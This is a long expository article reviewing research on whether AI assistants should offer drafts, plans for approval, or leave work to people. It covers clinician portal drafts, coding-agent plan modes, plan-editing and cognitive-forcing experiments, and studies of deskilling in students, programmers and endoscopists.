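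Most of these studies used GPT-4 or older models. In a larger and more recent study, Dartmouth researchers compared drafts from six commercial models with doctors' own replies in 146,000 portal conversations. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports that the drafts often ran too long, skipped follow-up questions, and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. It also reports that such drafts often create more editing work than they save. But the researchers measured how closely the drafts matched what doctors wrote, and Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) leaves the time doctors spend editing to future work. Doctors might accept a draft quite unlike the reply they would have written.

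### Edited, but not corrected

According to *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), a draft can fail by needing so much editing that it adds to the clinician's work, or because the clinician sends its poor parts to the patient unedited. Critics of drafts worry more about the second failure. They argue that people often send drafts unchanged, and that even a person who edits one has stopped considering other possible replies.

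Clinicians seem to send few AI drafts untouched in live use. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI drafts and describes the need for editing before sending as nearly universal. In one of the live studies in Hu's review, by Afshar and colleagues, clinicians used 17.5% of the drafts, and 2.6% with minimal or no edits. If both figures are shares of all drafts, clinicians sent about one in seven of the drafts they used with little or no change.

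However, someone who edits a draft has not necessarily checked it. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI drafts, four of which contained errors, and recorded what the doctors would have sent. According to PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 doctors, and only one doctor addressed all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. All the doctors worked from drafts, so the study can't show how many mistakes they would have made writing their own replies. It does show that qualified people can leave serious errors in a draft they are free to edit, and people in other fields also miss errors in automated advice.

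A draft's effect on thinking is harder to measure. Psychologists call the influence of a first figure or version on later judgements "anchoring". In a simulation by Chen and colleagues (2024), six cancer doctors answered 100 invented patient messages, some with GPT-4 drafts and some without. Their replies were longer and more alike when they had drafts. About 7% of the drafts would have put the patient at risk of severe harm or death. Danielle Bitterman, one of the researchers, told Mass General Brigham that keeping a human in the loop is essential but "isn't a single solution".

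Replies that grow more alike aren't necessarily worse, since some of the variation between doctors is carelessness. A draft can also influence people for the better. The Dartmouth team suggests using drafts to encourage doctors to be warmer, for instance by praising a patient for keeping to a treatment plan, and Tai-Seale's doctors did tend to keep the pleasantries while rewriting the substance. The danger is greater when the draft contains a decision that the person hasn't noticed. The charity's manager could spend an hour improving the case for the after-school club, and send a much better proposal, without thinking about the food bank. A plan attached to the draft might not prevent this, because some people read the draft first.

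### Gaps, comments and second versions

Supporters of drafts have several answers to this, one of which is to leave visible gaps. The manager can't overlook a blank where the club leader's pay should be, and can't send the budget until somebody looks up the figure and fills it in. But a gap, like a list of assumptions, can mark only what the assistant has identified as missing. Biro's faulty drafts contained factual errors and harmful omissions, and nothing on the page marked them. If a proposal also contains an unmarked error, a blank may even make it look more trustworthy than it should.

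Comments in the margin can cover more than gaps can. Petridis and colleagues suggest that the AI annotate its draft wherever it is uncertain and mention alternatives, partly to keep the person from fixating on its first attempt. The assistant could note beside the opening paragraph that it chose the club because of the guidance and that the food bank would also qualify. The manager would then see the decision while reading the paragraph it affects, rather than in a list at the end. As with gaps, though, the manager may assume that the assistant has checked every paragraph without a comment.

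Two contrasting versions would address anchoring more directly. In the literature review example, Petridis and colleagues imagine an AI that isn't sure whether to include unpublished papers and prepares one account with them and one without. For the charity, a page on the club beside a page on the food bank would make the choice almost impossible to miss. But the versions have to differ on the point that matters. The writers in Dhillon's study saw up to five suggestions at a time and still reported that the AI's text had influenced their opinions. Those suggestions were all attempts at the same next passage, though, and the design didn't require them to differ in opinion. Two proposals can also share a mistake, such as last year's attendance figure. And two versions take twice as long to read, which is a drawback when even a single draft has saved clinicians little time.

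Yoshida and colleagues hypothesise that someone who has worked hard on a prompt may feel bound to use the result, while a suggestion that took no effort to get is easy to throw away. They have not tested this. If they are right, the long specifications that Petridis's participants wrote would make a bad first draft harder to reject, and the assistant would do better to show a small piece of the work before the person has put much effort into describing it. For the grant proposal, that piece could be a single 300-word answer under whichever heading forces the choice between the club and the food bank. The manager would lose very little by deleting it.

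## The case for showing a plan first

Even a single 300-word answer commits the assistant to one programme. People who prefer a plan want the manager to choose the programme before the assistant starts the answer. If the manager reads the ten-line plan and replies that the club already has a funder, the assistant can start on the food bank without throwing any pages away.

A misunderstood task is easier to correct in a plan than in a finished product. A manager who receives six finished pages has to read them first, and will probably be looking for wrong figures and clumsy sentences. If the assistant has done the wrong task well, there may be none to find, and the manager may miss the larger mistake. A plan contains little besides the goal, so the manager is more likely to notice that the goal is wrong.

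The argument depends on people reading plans critically and improving them. Software developers have the most practice at this, because several years of work on coding agents have made plans a standard part of the job.

### Plan modes in coding agents

A plan mode is a setting in which a coding agent can read a project and propose changes but can't make them. In the guide to its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic recommends working in four phases. First, Claude reads files and answers questions. Then the developer asks for a detailed plan, which they can open in a text editor and rewrite. Once the developer approves the plan, Claude writes the code and checks it against the plan. Finally, Claude records the change in the project's history and submits it for review. Anthropic separates the phases because an agent that goes straight to coding may solve the wrong problem.

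In plan mode, Claude Code blocks edits until the user approves a plan, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. This is stricter than showing a plan and carrying on without approval, as agents do at the approver level of Feng and colleagues' scale.

Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, a lesson for engineering teams, includes a short sample plan for a web page where customers can check an insurance claim. The plan lists the three files that will change, the order of the work and the tests that will show the page works. It also includes a warning that the claims system accepts only 50 requests a second, so the page will have to store answers for reuse. Anthropic tells engineers to ask what the change could break, which step is riskiest and which options Claude rejected, and to keep revising the plan until a colleague who never saw the conversation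 could do the work from it alone. The team then saves the plan beside the code so that a reviewer can compare the two. In a separate set of tips, Anthropic suggests having a second Claude review the plan and going back to planning as soon as the work goes wrong.

Anthropic also advises developers to skip the plan for small changes, such as fixing a typo, renaming a variable or adding a log line. Its rule of thumb is "If you could describe the diff in one sentence, skip the plan". A diff is the list of lines that a change adds and removes. Planning is most useful when the developer is unsure of the approach, the change affects several files, or the code is unfamiliar.

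The rule works because a sentence that fully describes a small change is already the plan. The charity's manager needs no plan for "change the closing date in the covering letter to 3 March". "Write a grant proposal to this foundation" is also short, but it describes the task and leaves the content open. The rule is based on how much there is to explain, but a short instruction such as "Delete the donor database" can still do a lot of damage.

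Anthropic recommends starting in plan mode, but sessions on the Pro, Max and Team subscriptions now start in auto mode, in which a second model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. An engineer can use both modes by approving a plan and then letting Claude make the changes without asking about each one. Anthropic argues for fewer approval requests on the grounds that people soon stop reading them. Claude Code used to ask before most actions, and Anthropic writes in its guide that under that arrangement, "After the tenth approval you're not really reviewing anymore." Replacing dozens of small approvals with one large one helps if people read the plan more carefully than they read the tenth request.

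Coding agents also let developers undo work instead of planning it first. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before changing it, and Anthropic points out that a developer can let it try something risky and rewind if the attempt fails. That weakens the case for a plan when work is quick to do and easy to undo. However, the copies don't cover changes made by running commands, and a developer will rewind only after noticing that the attempt was wrong.

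### Who decides what

Usage records suggest that people keep the choice of goal for themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions included what to do, which approach to take and what counted as done. Execution decisions included which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

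A plan is meant to support that division of decisions, but the division could have arisen without one. A developer who types a detailed request has made many planning decisions without seeing a plan. The percentages also don't measure how much each decision mattered. Claude made about 30% of the planning decisions, and in some sessions those may have included the most important one.

Claude did less work per prompt for people who kept more control. It took about eight actions per prompt when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

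The study also offers some evidence about who can use a plan well. The model rated each user's expertise in the task based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. Anthropic then compared sessions of the same kind and estimated value. Novices' sessions ended in success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. The link may be partly circular, because the ratings of expertise and success came from the same transcripts. Still, it fits the idea that a person needs some knowledge of a subject to steer an agent through it. The charity's manager could judge a plan for a grant proposal but might have nothing useful to say about one for rebuilding the charity's website.

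Developers describe a similar division. For *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, researchers in Berlin surveyed 242 developers in August and September 2026, including 171 who used coding agents at least monthly. Of those 171, 83% wanted the person to do all or most of the work of deciding what a task must achieve, and 66% wanted the agent to do all or most of the implementing and testing. They were more divided on who should develop and criticise ideas in a specification or plan: 54% favoured the person, 31% an equal split and 15% the agent.

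On a familiar job with results that are easy to check, 34% of the users preferred continuous collaboration with the agent to a clean division of labour, compared with 78% on an unfamiliar job where mistakes wouldn't be obvious. This is close to Anthropic's advice about when a plan is worthwhile. In their written answers, users most often divided the work by phase. They would agree with the agent on the problem and the solution, leave it to implement the solution, and review the result.

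An agreed plan may also make that review easier. The same study quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who finds that reviewing code takes much less effort when he has already chosen the approach and written the specification, because he only has to check that the code does what he asked for.

Some respondents were less keen on being consulted. One wanted the agent to raise a few important decisions at checkpoints, and complained about agents that ask questions they could answer from the project's own files. Another found reading and judging an agent's ideas so repetitive that "I just sign a contract where the machine says it works". The researchers recruited through LinkedIn and their own contacts, and most respondents who named a country worked in Germany, so the percentages are only a rough guide to developers in general. These figures also measure what developers want, not whether reading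 a plan improves the result.

### What happened when people edited plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online. An agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo helped each person with six everyday tasks: exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The tasks were simulated, so no money moved. The agent wrote a plan in numbered steps, then turned each main step into a single action, such as a bank transfer.

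The researchers varied people's involvement at both stages. About half the participants could edit the plan by rewriting, adding, deleting or splitting steps, while the rest had to accept it as written. Separately, about half could approve each action before it ran, comment on it or replace it with their own. This produced four groups of 60 to 64 people. Three of the six original plans had faults. The researchers scored every plan from 1 to 5, with 5 for a plan that covered all the requirements in full detail.

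The table gives the scores before and after editing, and the share of participants in each group whose task ended correctly. Where the two groups that could edit had different averages after editing, the table gives both.

| Task | Original plan | After editing | Correct: no involvement | Correct: checked actions | Correct: edited plan | Correct: did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
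| Credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Television repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Editing made the plans slightly worse on average. It improved only one of the three faulty plans, the one for exchanging currency, and made the television repair plan worse. The people who did both had the best average result, at 56%, but the differences between the four groups' averages were not statistically significant.

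In the currency plan, the agent had put the two exchanges the user wanted into one step. Each step became one action, so the agent carried out one exchange and dropped the other. People could fix this by splitting the step, and the researchers had explained the rule in a tutorial beforehand. Even so, only 10% to 13% of those who could edit the plan ended up with both exchanges.

Editing lowered the scores of good plans partly because a plan that already scores 5, the maximum, can only stay the same or get worse. But editing did real harm on the alarm task, where the success rate fell significantly among people who could edit. Across all the tasks, participants used the delete button 394 times and the add button 183 times. Some complained that the plans were far too detailed, and they may have cut details that looked redundant but that the agent needed to fill in an action.

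He and colleagues had expected that editing a plan would also make people better at judging it. They asked participants whether they trusted each plan to give a correct outcome, and counted the answer as right if the person trusted a perfect plan or distrusted an imperfect one. Between 75% and 97% of each group answered correctly on tasks that began with good plans, but only 3% to 27% did on tasks that began with faulty ones. The four groups averaged 50% or 51%, about what someone would have scored by trusting every plan without reading it, since half the original plans were faulty.

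He and colleagues think the plans misled people because they looked sensible, with a clear, logical structure and a mention of most of what the user had asked for. One participant wrote that the plans looked nice and left no room for improvement. Another said they found the planning hard and mostly left the plans unchanged because "they looked fine". Checking the agent's actions didn't improve people's judgement of the results either. In each of the four groups, 64% to 66% of those judgements were right, excluding cases where editing had made the plan worse.

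About a third of the tasks with a perfect plan still ended wrongly. The plan for the trip to Japan was correct, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who checked its actions could catch this, and their success rate rose from 6% or less to more than 20%. He and colleagues conclude that involving people during the work helped more consistently than involving them in the planning.

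Involvement also took effort. Participants who edited plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and were less confident in the plans. Those who checked actions reported more effort and less confidence in the execution. The study was designed to take thirty minutes, but people who did both took so much longer that the researchers paid them for ten extra minutes.

GPT-3.5-turbo is several generations old, and a current model would be much less likely to lose a currency exchange or choose the wrong itinerary. If most plans are now good, more of them are like the alarm plan, which people could only leave alone or make worse. But clumsy edits probably do less harm now, because current agents turn each line into an action less mechanically. Participants also couldn't return to the plan once the work had begun, whereas Anthropic encourages Claude Code users to do so. The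 finding about trust seems more likely to hold, because better models write plans that look at least as convincing.

He and colleagues suggest showing the intended action beside each step, so that people can see what their edits will do. They also suggest that the agent first simulate the whole task, so that the person can see the outcome before deciding whether to change anything. This simulation is close to the test run that Petridis and colleagues recommend. It makes the plan less brief but gives the person a better chance of spotting a fault.

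### Making people question the plan

If people approve plans because they look sensible, cognitive forcing might make them check more carefully. Doctors and pilots already use it through checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) and found that it reduced people's acceptance of wrong advice more than explanations of the advice did. But people tended to dislike the designs that worked best.

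People in that research judged a single recommendation, whereas Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) applied cognitive forcing to plans. They had 214 people review AI work on five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, participants saw a plan and then a draft based on it, both of which GPT-4o had written in advance. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error (a wrong step, a missing step or unnecessary steps), which carried over into the draft.

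Participants rated how ready the work was, answered any questions given to their group, rated the work again and wrote feedback. One group picked a step in the plan and identified what the AI had assumed in choosing it, from a list or in their own words. Another group named the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both sets of questions, and a control group clicked a button to proceed.

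For the charity, a question about assumptions might be "What did you take for granted when you chose the after-school club?" A manager who saw "the club has no other funding" among the answers would object at once. A "what if" question might be "What if the attendance figures are wrong?" Answering that could improve the proposal's evidence without making the manager reconsider the club.

The statistically significant differences were all small. Cramér's V and r, the two measures of effect size in the table, both run from 0 to 1 here, and by convention 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium.

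| Outcome | Significant difference | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting work with an error | Lower with assumptions than with "what if" | V = 0.19 |
| Accuracy of feedback | Higher with assumptions than with "what if" | V = 0.12 |
| Changing the readiness rating | More often with assumptions than in the control group | V = 0.12 |
| Changing the readiness rating | More often with assumptions than with "what if" | V = 0.12 |
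| Mental effort of the questions | Lower with assumptions than with both sets | r = 0.12 |
| Helpfulness, as rated by participants | Higher with both sets than with assumptions | r = 0.17 |
| Helpfulness, as rated by participants | Higher with both sets than with "what if" | r = 0.10 |

People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and Ghosh and colleagues recommend that design. But the difference was significant only against the "what if" group, which accepted faulty work most often, so the experiment doesn't establish that asking about assumptions reduces overreliance compared with asking nothing.

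The results also contain an unexplained conflict. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group had about half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback. In the same model, people did better on tasks with errors, although the raw figures show them doing worse. Both reversals would make sense if the researchers had mistakenly used inaccurate feedback as the model's outcome. Whatever the reason, another experiment is needed to confirm the advantage of asking about assumptions.

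Ghosh and colleagues also report that people rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, even though these worked less well. The difference in ratings wasn't significant, though. But in separate interviews with 12 people who each tried both kinds of question and the control version, six preferred looking for assumptions, four preferred "what if" and one preferred no questions. Some found the questions a nuisance, and one said that "what if" had interrupted their thinking.

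Before any questions appeared, four of the 12 people interviewed read the plan first and used it to judge the draft. Five mainly read the draft, and three consulted the plan only when they needed it. The sample is small, but it suggests that people pay less attention to a plan when there is a draft beside it. A coding agent's plan mode avoids this problem by showing the plan on its own.

Both kinds of question led people to look at steps they had skipped and to return to the source material. One participant had skimmed the analysis of product reviews without knowing how to start checking it. When asked about assumptions, the participant went back to one step and noticed that the AI seemed to rely on information the source didn't contain. But GPT-4o wrote the lists of possible assumptions, so they could leave out any that the model failed to recognise. An assistant's own list of what it assumed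 has the same limitation.

### When a plan is a real check

A plan lets the manager check only the decisions it contains. Suppose the assistant proposes to study the foundation's guidance, select the most suitable programme, gather strong evidence and write clear answers under each heading. The manager would have no reason to object, and would approve the plan without learning that the assistant was going to choose the club. The plan that names the club and gives the reason is no longer than this one, and it lets the manager disagree with the choice.

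The manager also has to know something that bears on those decisions. For example, the manager can tell the assistant that the club has a funder, which the assistant doesn't know. In He's experiment, the fault in the currency plan was in how the agent turned steps into actions, which most people had never had to think about before the tutorial. Plans give people more they can judge when they leave out such mechanics and concentrate on goals, amounts, exclusions and assumptions.

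The finished work also has to match the approved plan. If the manager agrees to a request for £18,000 and the finished proposal asks for £20,000, showing the plan first helps only if someone compares the two. Anthropic suggests giving that comparison to a separate agent that sees the plan and the finished change but not the reasoning between them. This would catch a departure from the plan, but not a mistake in the plan itself.

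Finally, the person has to be willing to reject a plan. A manager who has approved fifty plans without changing a word may have an excellent assistant or may have stopped reading, and the list of approvals would look the same either way. An occasional plan with a deliberate mistake, like those Ghosh and colleagues used, would show whether the manager is still reading.

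## The case for leaving part of the work to the person

Some people want the assistant to leave part of the work undone so that users keep the ability to do it themselves. A manager who checks a plan, for example, draws on what they learned by writing proposals. If the assistant writes every proposal for the next three years, the proposals may well be excellent, but the manager will get little practice at writing them, and a successor may never get any.

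Liu and colleagues compare assistants with human mentors. In their example, a student asks a mentor to solve one coding problem after another. Eventually the mentor notices that the student is learning only to rely on help, and stops to talk about it. An assistant would solve the tenth problem as readily as the first. Liu and colleagues call current systems short-sighted because they answer at once and in full, and hardly ever decline except on safety grounds.

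Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI weakens the critical judgement and subject knowledge people need to supervise AI agents well, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". If they are right, drafts and plans become less safe over time, since both depend on a person who can tell when something is wrong.

### Solving problems after the AI has gone

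Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 Americans online for three randomised experiments. In the first, people worked through 15 fraction problems, the easiest of which were similar to 5/6 − 1/3. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had already given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so a person could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone did the same last three problems alone. Anyone could press a button to skip a problem. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, so a wrong guess had no penalty, and the researchers therefore treated skipping as giving up.

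The second experiment repeated the first with some corrections, and the third used reading-comprehension questions. The table shows how people did on the last three problems, when nobody had AI.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
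| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerated the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass that test by copying, so the AI group kept more of its weak members. When the researchers repeated the experiment, they gave everyone a short test before the AI appeared, and the gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6. That gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping problems wasn't. The evidence that people do worse alone after using AI is therefore stronger than the evidence that they give up more easily.

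The sudden loss of the AI may also have played a part. In the repeat, the comparison group lost a sidebar too, but it held only worked solutions they had already seen. Losing a machine that answers every question is more annoying, and people who were paid a flat fee may have skipped problems for that reason. Liu and colleagues suggest two other explanations. Getting answers in seconds may make unaided work feel too slow, and people who never struggle through a problem don't find out what they can do.

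In the repeat, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group. People chose how to use the AI, so the hints may not be the reason for the higher score. The few who had the AI but didn't use it solved 89%, 12 points more than the comparison group, although neither group had used AI. The two groups must have differed in some way that the opening test didn't detect.

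The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and the final problems followed immediately. Liu and colleagues don't know whether the effect lasts until the next day or builds up over months of use.

### Practice scores and exam scores

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students learning mathematics. One group practised in the ordinary way, another used a GPT-4 chatbot that would supply answers, and a third used a tutor version that, according to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*, gave hints without revealing the answer.

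Students who practiced with the open chatbot scored 48% higher during practice than students without AI, and those who practiced with the tutor scored 127% higher. On a later exam taken without help, students who had used the open chatbot scored 17% worse than those who had never had AI, while those who had used the tutor scored about the same.

The tutor's result only partly supports the case for assistants holding back. Hints seem to have prevented the harm that answers did, but the students who got them learned no more than they would have from practising alone, despite far better practice scores. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have concluded that both tools were a great success. The students with the open chatbot didn't recognise that their performance had fallen, according to a later paper, *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026).

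*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a similar gap with logic puzzles. People scored higher while they could ask an AI for help than they did alone afterwards. In the final, unaided phase, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. But people chose whether to ask, and weaker solvers may have been more likely to do so.

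### How programmers used the same assistant

People do school mathematics and logic puzzles as exercises, to get better at them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied something closer to learning on the job. They gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half had a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes, with instructions to work as fast as possible, and then took a quiz without AI.

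The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was widest on debugging. The programmers without AI had run into more errors, and the researchers think they learned more by having to resolve them. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance. Everyone with AI completed both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time on the second.

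Shen and Tamkin then watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted most of its members into six patterns.

| What the programmer did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked only for code and pasted it in | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI check or fix the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
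| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Took finished code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people who asked about concepts or asked for explanations averaged about 69%, slightly higher than the programmers without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. But people chose their own approach, as with the hints in Liu's experiment, so programmers who wanted to understand Trio may have asked more questions and also studied the answers harder. The groups are also small, and Anthropic says the analysis doesn't show that the way people used the AI caused their scores.

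Even so, the table suggests that people can learn when an assistant returns finished work. The two highest scorers received finished code and asked about it afterwards. The lowest scorers did more of the coding themselves than the people who pasted in answers, but they had the AI find errors, which was a skill the quiz tested. Leaving part of the work to a person protects a skill only if that part exercises it. If the assistant writes the grant proposal and leaves the manager to format the budget, the manager learns nothing about making a case to a funder.

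Shen and Tamkin didn't test an agent, but they expect agents to harm learning more than the chat assistant they tested did, because people using agents spend less time working out what to ask.

### Experienced doctors without their AI

The best-known evidence that people can lose a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. A meta-analysis of 20 trials found that AI raised the share of examinations in which doctors detected an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points.

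In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors performed colonoscopies without AI before and after they began using it. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the introduction with 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unaided examinations before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards.

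A before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused the fall. The "before" period was mostly autumn and the "after" period mostly winter, and no group of doctors worked through the same months without AI. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination, so other differences may have gone unnoticed. The number of advanced adenomas, the type that matters most, stayed about the same per examination.

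Budzyń and colleagues warn of selection bias and confounding in their own study. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also advised caution about concluding that AI alone was to blame. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that doctors lose skills this way.

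A Norwegian trial has since produced a different result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
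|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, neither group did significantly better or worse than at the start. The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain of four points disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. For the experienced doctors, the range of uncertainty excludes a fall as large as the one in the Polish study, though the two studies counted different growths. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest effect on them.

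Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A doctor who expects the screen to mark growths may look around less, and might go back to searching properly a few weeks after the system is removed. If so, the Polish result shows a temporary habit rather than a lasting loss of skill. But patients examined on days without the system would still be worse off.

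### Workers who kept what they learned

Some people learn from AI's work. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI tool to suggest replies during live conversations. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, summarises the results. Agents with the tool resolved 15% more issues an hour, and newer and less skilled agents gained most. When the tool went down, agents who had used it kept some of their gains. Less experienced agents also seemed to have picked up stronger colleagues' ways of communicating through the tool's suggestions.

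The tool in effect gave each agent a draft. Tsipursky suggests that agents get useful feedback when they revise a suggested reply, see how the customer reacts and handle the next case, while a student who copies a solution misses the practice the exercise was meant to provide. No experiment has separated these explanations. The study covered one firm, and comparing performance during outages is weaker evidence than a randomised trial of retained skill. But the study shows that an assistant can supply complete text without making novices worse at their jobs.

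Teaching by AI has also produced good results. Maier and colleagues cite research in which AI tutors set up to follow good teaching practice outperformed active learning in class, and a study in which AI-generated math hints led to learning gains comparable to those from human tutors' hints. They also cite evidence that an interactive assistant's explanations can support learning more than the answers alone.

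AI often seems to have little lasting effect on people's skills, good or bad. Shen and Tamkin cite a study in which consultants with no technical background could do data science with AI but not after losing access to it. The researchers who ran it compared the AI to an exoskeleton. Maier and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of coding studies that found higher productivity during use and no significant effect on learning. This may be perfectly fine for a person who will always have access to AI.

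### Telling people how they use the assistant

If learning depends on how people use an assistant, a designer could try to change their habits without withholding help. Maier and colleagues tested two ways to do this with 704 people, who practised fractions and then took a test without AI. The assistant gave general guidance by default and a complete answer only when explicitly asked.

One group saw feedback between problems. It described how much help they had asked for so far and what this meant for their skills, and prompted them to think about whether they understood the method. A second group earned 10 points for a correct answer with no AI or only general guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. A third group had both the feedback and the points, a fourth had the assistant with neither, and a fifth had no AI.

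The feedback cut the odds of asking for a full answer by about half (an odds ratio of 0.47) and raised the odds of a correct answer on the test by about half (1.51). For example, someone who would otherwise have asked for the answer on half the problems would ask for it on about a third, and someone with a 50% chance of solving a test problem would instead have about a 60% chance. The points had no detectable effect on either outcome.

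In the trial, unlike in the comparisons of hints and answers, the researchers chose at random who saw the feedback, so the group that saw it didn't ask for fewer answers simply because its members were keener. It's unclear whether people would still read such messages after a month, since people also stop reading approval requests. The messages also suit people who have come to practise fractions, whereas the charity's manager might reasonably resent being told that they had delegated eleven proposals in a row.

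### Supervising agents without practice

Mitchell and colleagues build on a 1983 paper in which Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. As a machine takes over more of a job, the human operator gets less practice and knows less about what is happening, but still has to step in for unusual cases, which are the hardest.

They argue that AI agents make the problem worse. An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and the person supervising it is usually also trying to get the task done. Training could then reinforce the problem. A tired supervisor approves work quickly, especially if it reads smoothly. If developers count those approvals as successes and train on them, the next model will produce more confident summaries and plans that are easier to skim, and supervisors will look at them even less closely.

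This is a position paper, and Mitchell and colleagues call for research on how far these abilities decline in different settings. The evidence they cite comes largely from people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay or examining a patient. It supports the idea that people get worse at work they no longer practise, but it doesn't establish that supervising an agent itself causes the decline. The Norwegian trial also suggests that people keep at least one skill after a period of AI use.

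They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, they reply, whereas an agent takes actions the user has to authorise, often while it is still working. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to get used to them. Both points are reasonable, but rapid improvement could also reduce the number of mistakes supervisors need to catch.

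Several of the proposed remedies deliberately leave work to the person. The person can record their own view before seeing the agent's, which also guards against anchoring. They can also decide whether and when to see the AI's answer. Organisations can have staff do their core task without AI at regular intervals, or rotate them between doing it with and without AI. The charity's manager might write one proposal in five, choosing one with a distant deadline. This maintains the manager's skill without making the assistant worse at the other four.

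### Messages that people wished they had written themselves

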